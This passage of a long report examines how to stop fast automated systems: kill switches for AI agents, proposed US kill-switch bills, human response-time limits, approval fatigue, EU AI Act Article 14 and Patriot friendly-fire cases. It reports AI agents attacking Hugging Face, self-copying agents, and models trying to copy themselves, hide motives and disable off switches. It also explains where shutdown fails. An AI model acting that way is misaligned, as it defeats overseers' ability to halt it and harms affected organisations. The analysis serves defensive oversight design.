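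Failing open also needs careful design. The older traffic software kept running, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, which many customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. A clear "no score available" would have let each customer decide what to do. Cloudflare said in December that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

An operator can also limit how long a check fails open. Suppose a firm can tolerate 300 unchecked actions. In the earlier example, with 90 requests a second, 33 actions a second go through unchecked, so the service would reach the limit in about nine seconds and then start refusing requests. This lets the service keep running through a brief slowdown without leaving actions unchecked for hours, but the limit has to be low enough that the firm can find and repair whatever got through.

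### What a stop has to reach in an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Koch places checks just before the software carries out an action, because they can still prevent its effects. Koch also warns that a harmful sequence can be made up of steps that each look harmless, so a check needs to take earlier steps into account.

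Stopping the model prevents it from choosing new actions, but much of what it has started can continue:

| What can continue | Example | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Requests already sent | A payment to a supplier | Ask the bank to cancel or reverse it |
| Queued and scheduled work | A program due to run at midnight | Clear the queue and the schedule |
| Programs the agent started | A script on a rented server | End the script on that server |
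| Copies and helper agents | Ten agents working on parts of the task | Prevent new copies, then stop the existing ones |
| Valid credentials | A digital key to a customer database | Revoke the key wherever it works |

It helps to revoke an agent's credentials early, because doing so can block copies of the agent that nobody has found. But revocation may not take effect immediately, because many services accept an access token (a temporary digital key) until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. If a token lasts an hour and the operator stops the agent five minutes after the token is issued, any other program that holds the token may be able to use it for another 55 minutes. Revoking a credential that several systems share also stops the healthy ones, so each agent should have its own.

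When agents can start other agents, the operator has to block new copies before stopping the agents already running. If every agent starts another one each minute, one agent becomes 1,024 after ten minutes. If the operator then stops 500 of them, the remaining 524 grow to 1,048 a minute later. With new copies blocked, the operator could stop all 1,024 in about two minutes at 500 a minute.

A sudden stop can also leave work half done. An agent moving customer records might be stopped after deleting them from the old database but before copying all of them to the new one. As with a trading firm's unwanted position, somebody then has to take further action to reach a safe state. Designers can make recovery easier by having the agent copy and verify all the records before it deletes any, so that a stop at any point leaves at least one complete set.

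The tools for stopping an agent should not depend on systems that the agent can change or overload. Cloudflare's staff lost access to some of their repair tools because the outage they were trying to fix also affected those tools. An operator who has to log in through a failing system, or get a list of running copies from the agent's own software, could have the same problem.

An operator also has to know which agents are causing the trouble. In August 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face on 11–13 July. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its agents until 20 July, a week after it ended. A kill switch is of little use during such a delay because the people who could use it don't know they need to. Records that link each action to an agent and its owner can shorten the delay.

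### Proposed kill-switch laws in the United States

The Hugging Face incident led members of the US Congress to propose several laws on stopping AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. A draft of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to be able to stop inference (the computing that produces a model's output), cut off users' access, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use.

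According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

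WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two other proposals that take different approaches. The Frontier Act mainly covers audits but would also let the government suspend a company's AI development. The Stop Rogue AI Act covers tracking agents.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who could order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down large AI systems | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
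| Frontier Act | Require audits and allow limits on development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in July 2026; a sponsor outlined changes in November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have NIST write guidelines for finding, monitoring and controlling agents | Nobody, as announced | Announced on 9 September 2026 but not yet introduced at that time |

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act say that no current law guarantees that a company can shut down its most powerful models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who compares the requirement to brakes that let a car go faster. He argues that companies able to control their agents will win more customers. The office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a shutdown requirement,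 but support for the general idea is little evidence that this bill would work.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that a shutdown requirement may be hard to implement and that AI models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. A company can stop inference on its own computers, but this does not stop a copy running elsewhere. The requirement would therefore work best alongside the tracking that the Stop Rogue AI Act proposes.

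TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown order could disrupt businesses that depend on a model. A hospital or bank might have no safe state without the model. The bill addresses this with a graduated response that can begin with a slowdown. Cutting an agent's action rate to a tenth cuts exposure to a tenth if stopping it takes just as long, but this doesn't help if a single action could cause the catastrophe.

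The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to outsiders. The attack began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The Frontier Act seems better suited to such cases, since its suspension power covers a company's development work.

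The sponsors' summary says companies must be able to shut a system down but gives no time limit, so a company that needed a day might still claim to comply. A report could also take up to 15 days to arrive, too late for the government to stop a fast-moving incident. The company would have to act first, and a federal order would matter mainly if the company refused or the danger lasted for days.

On 26 November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the old Congress ended in early January. Otherwise, someone would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may then improve, because Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership and Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump dismissed calls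 for AI regulation in September, and a bill would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

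## What people can do in the time that is left

Somebody has to decide to use a kill switch before it can help. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, engineers took far longer to reach the right decision than to carry it out. How long people need depends on how clearly they can see the problem and what else they are doing.

### The parts of a response

A person who intervenes has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Suppose a clerk supervising refund software needs 10 seconds to notice an alert, 30 to understand that the refunds are wrong, 15 to decide to halt them and 5 to do it. An alarm that halves the time to notice saves only 5 of the 60 seconds. A standing rule to halt the software whenever the refund rate doubles could save much more, because the clerk would not have to find the cause first. Knight Capital had no comparable rule for halting its router.

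People tend to understand problems more slowly when a system is automated. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that people who only monitor a system detect failures later and have to work out what state it is in before they can intervene. The faster the system runs, the more its state changes while they work this out.

### The chance of being too late

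The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, estimates the chance of human failure with a method called IDHEAS-ECA. The overall chance is

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pc is the chance that people make a mistake even though they have enough time. Pt is the chance that they run out of time:

Pt = P(time required > time available)

The time available to operators starts when they have received and acknowledged a warning and ends when the plant would cross a safety limit, so a late warning leaves them less time.

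Most crews take about the same time over a task, but a few take far longer. For this reason, the NRC recommends a log-normal distribution for the time required, which has a long tail of slow responses. Suppose the median response takes 60 seconds and the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time) is 0.5. Then

Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(time available / 60) / 0.5)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With 180 seconds available, ln(3) / 0.5 is about 2.2, and 1.4% of the curve lies above that. The table compares this with SPAR-H, an older method that starts from a basic error rate of 1% for diagnosing a problem and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as the time available.

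| Time available | Too late, by the time formula | SPAR-H time multiplier | Failed diagnosis under SPAR-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 s | 1.4% | 1 | 1% |
| 60 s | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| 40 s | 79% | 10 | 10% |
| 30 s | 92% | None; failure is certain | 100% |

The SPAR-H figures apply if the analyst treats the 60-second median as the normal time for the task. A more cautious analyst would choose a longer time and get higher figures. The two methods also count different things, since SPAR-H includes mistakes as well as lateness. Still, SPAR-H gives the same result for 60 seconds as for 180, although a crew with only 60 seconds would be late half the time. It lowers the error rate for extra time only when people have more than 30 minutes, which a fast system never allows.

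According to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, SPAR-H's own documents do not clearly explain where its multipliers came from. To assess events at nuclear plants, the NRC has been exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method it developed in 2019.

The accuracy of the time formula depends on the times entered into it. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that a single figure can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. The NRC says that using one value for the time available makes Pt too low. If the time available in the example has a median of 180 seconds but varies as much as the response time does, the chance of responding too late rises from 1.4% to 6%.

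Practice can make response times more consistent, but this helps only if people have more time than a typical response takes. With 90 seconds available, halving the spread of response times cuts the share of late responses from 21% to 5%. With 60 seconds, halving the spread doesn't change the share, and with 30 it removes the few unusually fast responses that would have been in time. If acceleration cuts the time available from 180 seconds to 60, the median response time has to fall to 20 seconds to keep the share of late responses at 1.4%.

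People can hurry, but the formula for Pt assumes a normal pace, and the NRC counts time pressure under Pc because it leads to mistakes. If Pc is 2%, the overall chance of failure is 3.4% with 180 seconds and 51% with 60. Hurrying would lower the 51% only if it prevented more failures from lateness than it added from mistakes.

The recommendation to use a log-normal distribution is based largely on how long nuclear crews took to complete tasks, so it may not suit traders or programmers. But the NRC has also applied the method to shorter emergencies, including a confined-space scenario in which people had 60 seconds.

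### One person and many systems

The formula for lateness treats one problem at a time, but a supervisor may be responsible for ten machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working again. If an AI agent works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage at once, is (1 + 9) / 1 = 10.

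If the agents become ten times as fast, each finishes its nine minutes of work in 0.9 minutes. If the person still needs a minute for each interaction, fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage, falls from 10 to 1.9. Total output stays the same, because the person still handles one agent a minute and each interaction leads to the same amount of work. The firm gets more work done with the faster agents only if the person spends less time on each interaction or the agents need attention less often, which puts pressure on the person to skim.

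Even a fan-out of 10 would probably be too high in practice. Olsen and Goodrich note that a person has to remember the state of each robot, so interactions take longer as robots are added. If each interaction takes two minutes when there are many agents, the fan-out in the first example falls to 5.5. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. Neglect time depends on both how long a robot can work alone and how long its supervisor thinks it can. A supervisor who checks after three minutes on an agent that could have worked for nine has time for only four agents.

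Fan-out is also an average, and several agents may need help at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer at most one question per period. An agent that asks early can continue with other work while it waits. But if it could have found the answer itself, its question may delay another agent that needs the person. Such a delay can decide the outcome of an emergency. If two faults occur together, each with a 90-second deadline, a person who needs 60 seconds for each will finish the second after 120 seconds, 30 seconds too late. A supervisor who is fully occupied in normal operation would finish even later.

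### Alarm floods

On 24 July 1994, lightning disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and an explosion followed about five hours later. Yokogawa's *Too Much Information* quotes the incident report's finding that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion. They were supposed to recognise, acknowledge and act on one alarm every 2.3 seconds on average. At times that morning, they did nothing but acknowledge alarms.

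More time might not have been enough, because some of the information was wrong or missing. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), the control system showed a shut valve as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

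Industry guides now set limits on alarm rates. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports that three of them, including EEMUA 191, treat a long-term average of 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, gives the example of an alarm flood that starts at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. Milford Haven had the equivalent of 257 in ten minutes. EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024), also has a stricter target of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. Researchers who examined 37 consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants found that about a third met this target.

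These limits come largely from companies' practical experience, so they are more useful as warning signs than as proof that an operator can cope. HPOG, an oil and gas group that works on human performance, describes an Australian gas plant where operators routinely ignored 300 to 400 alarms a day before it exploded in 1998. If one operator had received all of them, the rate would have been 13 to 17 an hour, only slightly above the supposed maximum.

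HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends that every alarm have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out. When a process speeds up, an alarm can stop leaving enough time even if nobody changes its settings. HPOG's checklist includes a check for alarms that call for actions the plant should have automated. If the response takes 60 seconds and the operator has only 30, an automatic trip is the better choice.

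### Taking over from automation

Automated driving has produced some of the best measurements of how long people take to intervene. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Bo Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies, many of them in simulators. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request to take control. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the experiment. Conditions that raised the average also tended to make response times more variable, so a system that allows only for the average delay would not give the slowest drivers enough time.

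At 100 km/h, a car travels about 75 metres in 2.7 seconds. The usual measure of takeover time ends when the driver first steers, brakes or takes hold of the controls, so it doesn't measure whether the driver understood the situation or chose the right action.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reports that, in later research on people who supervise remote or multiple vehicles, the time available is consistently among the strongest predictors of how well they take over. Time often matters more than experience, so experienced staff are a poor substitute for an earlier warning.

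People may also fail to intervene even when they have time, because they expect the machine to act. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports that 21 of the 76 drivers in this test-track experiment crashed even though they had their eyes on the object. A system that checks only whether the driver is looking at the road would have missed the problem.

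Reliable automation can also weaken the skills people need to take over from it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced an AI tool, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the framework for AI agents on power grids, warn that the agent's performance figures would not reveal such a loss, so they want regular drills without the agent.

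### Approving an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they run a program or change a file, but a fast agent can send requests far faster than the person can consider them.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. The paper calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly goes wrong. Reviewers also struggle to follow the details they need because, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agents produce long, dense records spread over several components, some of which change or disappear before anyone can review them. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Asking reviewers to decide first could reduce this bias, but it would take up more of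 their already limited time.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show that they approve carelessly. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The important measure is the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop, which can't be calculated from the approval rate.

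Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when they think it necessary. Anthropic suggests that this may be an effective way to supervise, but the figures do not show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm. They also come from a company that benefits when customers trust its agents to work alone.

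Adding senior reviewers does not remove the bottleneck. The Straits Times cites reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Senior engineers may spot more errors, but they have no more time in the day than junior engineers, and there are usually fewer of them.

### Is oversight at speed only nominal?

Critics argue that a person who cannot realistically intervene adds little safety and mainly takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, calls this position the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person in charge of an automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails.

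An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in March 2018. US accident investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but alerted the car's operator only 0.2 seconds before it. Prosecutors charged the operator, not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But the investigators also found that the operator had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The case is therefore better evidence that operators get blamed than that this operator could have done nothing.

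Milford Haven and the Volvo experiment show that people can fail even when they are present and watching. Patriot missile crews, who may have only seconds to question an automated classification, face a similar problem. In each case the person was trying to catch individual faults as they happened, so these cases don't show that human control has to fail at high speed.

The opposing view is that people should control limits and modes and leave individual decisions to machines. This view underlies Manheim's proposal that people adjust limits at their own pace. A person might set the largest refund an agent can issue, the number it can issue in an hour, and when it must switch to a slower mode. Zhang and colleagues would rely on preset limits for the fastest tasks they give to agents, and have people approve an agent's plans at checkpoints when there are minutes or hours to spare. For grid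 schedules that change every 15 minutes, they reject having a person review the agent's complete plan each time, because the person could not digest it before the next one was due.

Tests of robot swarms offer some support for this view. A project funded by DARPA, the US military research agency, had one person command more than 100 ground and air vehicles in mock cities. IEEE Spectrum reports that in one particularly hard experiment, commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time. They could manage so many vehicles because they did not drive each one. According to Oregon State University, whose researchers took part, they chose "plays" for the swarm and made small adjustments, much as a quarterback does. But the results concern workload and completed missions, so a commander who did well on both may still not notice that a vehicle is about to hit somebody.

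Limits can also reduce the number of requests people must answer. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reports that confining Claude Code to approved files and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. A person who had faced 100 requests would then face 16, and could spend about six times as long on each. This is safe only if the approved area contains nothing the agent could badly damage.

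Preset limits can miss a fault that nobody foresaw. An opinion article on Mondaq, a legal and business commentary site, proposes having other AI systems watch the agents and alert a person when something looks wrong. A monitor can keep up with an agent, but it may miss the same faults, and the person it alerts still needs time to understand the problem, so the agent has to pause or slow down in the meantime.

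On balance, the evidence favours limits over individual approvals for fast, repetitive decisions, as Citigroup's hard blocks also suggest. The evidence is weaker for new kinds of decision, where people may not know what limits to set. Having people approve limits instead of individual decisions also makes it fairer to hold them responsible, because they have time to consider what they are approving. It is no longer fair if a manager demands a limit too loose to stop anything and then blames the employee who signed it.

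### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and so are some medical devices. An agent that writes code for an office is not high-risk merely because it is fast.

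The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. These measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

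Article 14's stop requirement refers to a safe state, which makes it stronger than a requirement to cut the power. Cutting the power might not be enough for a system such as a hospital's ordering software. However, Article 14 does not set a maximum stop time. A regulator could argue that people cannot oversee a system "effectively" if its stop button takes effect only after the harm is done, but the provider and the regulator would have to agree on how much time people need.

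*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that some traditional tools will work for agents. Oversight is difficult when agents act at superhuman speed and interact with one another, and some of their actions may be impossible to roll back. Effective oversight may also be expensive and remove much of the benefit of letting an agent work alone. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so a provider could answer some of these objections with preset limits and an automatic stop, as long as people could still override the system. The rule is stricter for many systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

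These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

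## Automated air and missile defence

The EU AI Act excludes military systems. Article 14's stop requirement would not suit many of them, because a ship or base under missile attack may have no safe state. Air and missile defences can also kill friendly crews by firing at the wrong target. In 2003, US Army units operating Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft in 11 days.

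### From detection to firing

Air defence systems generally go through five steps:

1. **Detect.** A radar picks up an object and tracks its position, speed and direction.
2. **Classify.** Software compares the track with the flight patterns of known aircraft and missiles. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system also sends out a signal, and friendly aircraft should return a coded reply automatically.
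3. **Assign.** The system ranks the threats and matches each one with a launcher that can reach it.
4. **Fire.** An operator or the software orders the launch.
5. **Assess.** The radar shows whether the threat is gone. If it isn't, the battery may have time to fire again.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017), but the few extra seconds this gives them help only if somebody realises that the target is wrong.

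Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat during the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step.

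Ships can have even less time. A ship's radar cannot detect a missile flying just above the waves until it comes over the horizon, about 28 km away if the radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile is at 5 metres. Suppose the ship has to intercept the missile at least 5 km away, and its interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there. The ship then has about 70 seconds to detect, classify, assign and fire if the missile flies at 300 metres a second, and about 20 seconds if it flies at 900. If ten of the faster missiles appear together and an operator needs 5 seconds to approve each shot, only four shots will be in time.

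Slow weapons can also overwhelm an operator if there are enough of them. A drone flying at 180 km/h takes more than nine minutes to cover 28 km, which is plenty of time for one decision. But Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, an average of about 170 a day, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

### Why holding fire may not be the safer default

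An air defence system can shoot down a friendly aircraft or let a hostile missile through. Holding fire prevents the first error but can cause the second, so "fail-closed" is ambiguous here until someone specifies which error the default should prevent.

| What fails | Default that protects friendly aircraft | Default that protects the ship or base |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft sends no IFF reply | Hold fire until other evidence shows that it is hostile | Treat it as hostile |
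| A battery loses contact with headquarters | Hold fire | Let the crew fire in self-defence |
| An operator does not respond in time | Do not launch | Launch |

The better default depends partly on how many friendly and hostile objects are in the air. During the 30 days of major fighting in Iraq in 2003, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Software that recognised every hostile missile but mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile would have raised 9 correct alarms and about 41 false ones, so about 18% of its alarms would have been correct. In a massed attack with 900 missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, the same software would raise 900 correct alarms and one false one.

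Even an 18% chance that the target is a missile may justify firing. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 30 people and that interceptors never miss. If the target might instead be a friendly two-seat jet, firing saves lives on average when the chance that it is a missile exceeds 2 / (2 + 30), or about 6%. If it might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the chance has to exceed 290 / (290 + 30), or about 91%. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence while there is still time.

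The same disagreement arises over how quickly to field new defences. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. His memo speeds up approvals for the equipment but does not change the rules on using it in operations.

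### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado, a British jet with a crew of two, was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery began to track it. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The jet did not reply to the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

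The Tornado met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The lack of an IFF reply counted as evidence that the object was hostile. But the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning. The check was fail-open for friendly aircraft, because a broken transmitter made a shot more likely.

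The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although the jet's faulty equipment might not have replied to that signal either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The inquiry calls this lack of a direct link "autonomous" operation, a term that does not mean the battery fired automatically. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the jet as friendly.

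The crew were fully trained and followed the rules of engagement. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), also found that they had followed existing procedures. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

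The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off. He also wanted engineers to modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. The aircrew could then use the existing procedures for flying without IFF, which had not helped a crew who did not know their IFF had failed.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could then decide to engage a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

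On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who controlled several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newest missile, PAC-3, uses its own seeker as it nears the target. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots hit the aircraft as its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

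Putting the launchers on standby blocked the launch but did not cancel the decision to launch, so it worked only until someone made them ready again. The commanders had added this human step, but the person who took it did not realise, or did not remember, that it would fire a missile. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode would have been safer, because an operator would then have had to authorise the shot separately.

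An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both shootdowns had done what they were trained to do. He also doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

Accounts do not fully agree on how automatic Patriot was in the Tornado case. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew who considered the target and launched, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns largely to the Army's uncritical use of automatic mode. The Defense Science Board says more generally that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. Whether the crew or the system launches, a crew who always accept the software's classification add little protection.

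### What changed afterwards

The Defense Science Board otherwise considered Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success, since at least eight of its nine engagements of enemy missiles had succeeded and none of the missiles had caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board thought that a largely automatic design suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had performed poorly in exercises before the war, and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft.

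The immediate response to the second shootdown was to require Air Force approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so Hawley says the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to intercept, so we can't tell from the war what harm the new default might have done. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

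The Army later added more oversight to the firing process. It also began training crews on scenarios similar to the 2003 shootdowns and teaching them how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that training did not become much longer, and that soldiers still left these jobs too soon to become truly proficient. Operators continued to make similar mistakes in tests of new software, especially in situations they had not practised.

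Hawley is less confident than the Board that more operator control would solve the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's review, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are poor at this kind of monitoring and that a poorly trained crew leaves a system fully automatic in practice. He still supports automatic operation against massed missile attacks, where operators who insist on controlling too much could lose the base. The Board's proposal therefore depends on the Army giving operators enough training and information to use the extra control well.

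### Does the Navy do better with Aegis?

Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system for ships, can also fire automatically, but its crews can be more selective about when it does. They can control shots manually, have the system prepare shots for approval, or let it fire at tracks that meet conditions the ship's captain has approved beforehand. For example, a captain might allow automatic fire at fast, low missiles coming from one direction and require a person's approval for everything else. Aegis also has a switch that blocks all firing. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing and gave operators few ways to influence its decisions.

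*Summary of "AI Safety and Automation Bias"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes much of the contrast between Patriot and Aegis to the organisations that use them. Armed services can use the same technology differently depending on their training, certification, doctrine and procedures, which can encourage or reduce automation bias. CSET concludes that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, but that accidents remain possible, especially when operators are under stress.

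This comparison is useful for designing modes and training, but it does not prove that the Navy's approach is safer. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was descending to attack, but the ship's own data showed it climbing. The captain approved the shot, so keeping a human in the loop did not prevent the shootdown. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as evidence that flaws in buying and developing military software contribute to accidents.

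In a friendly-fire incident in December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected. A ship also often operates in emptier airspace than a Patriot battery near a busy air base. A fair comparison of the two systems would need the number of friendly aircraft each tracked, the number of threats it faced and how often crews used each mode. Without those figures, a few accidents with each system cannot show which approach is safer.

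### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

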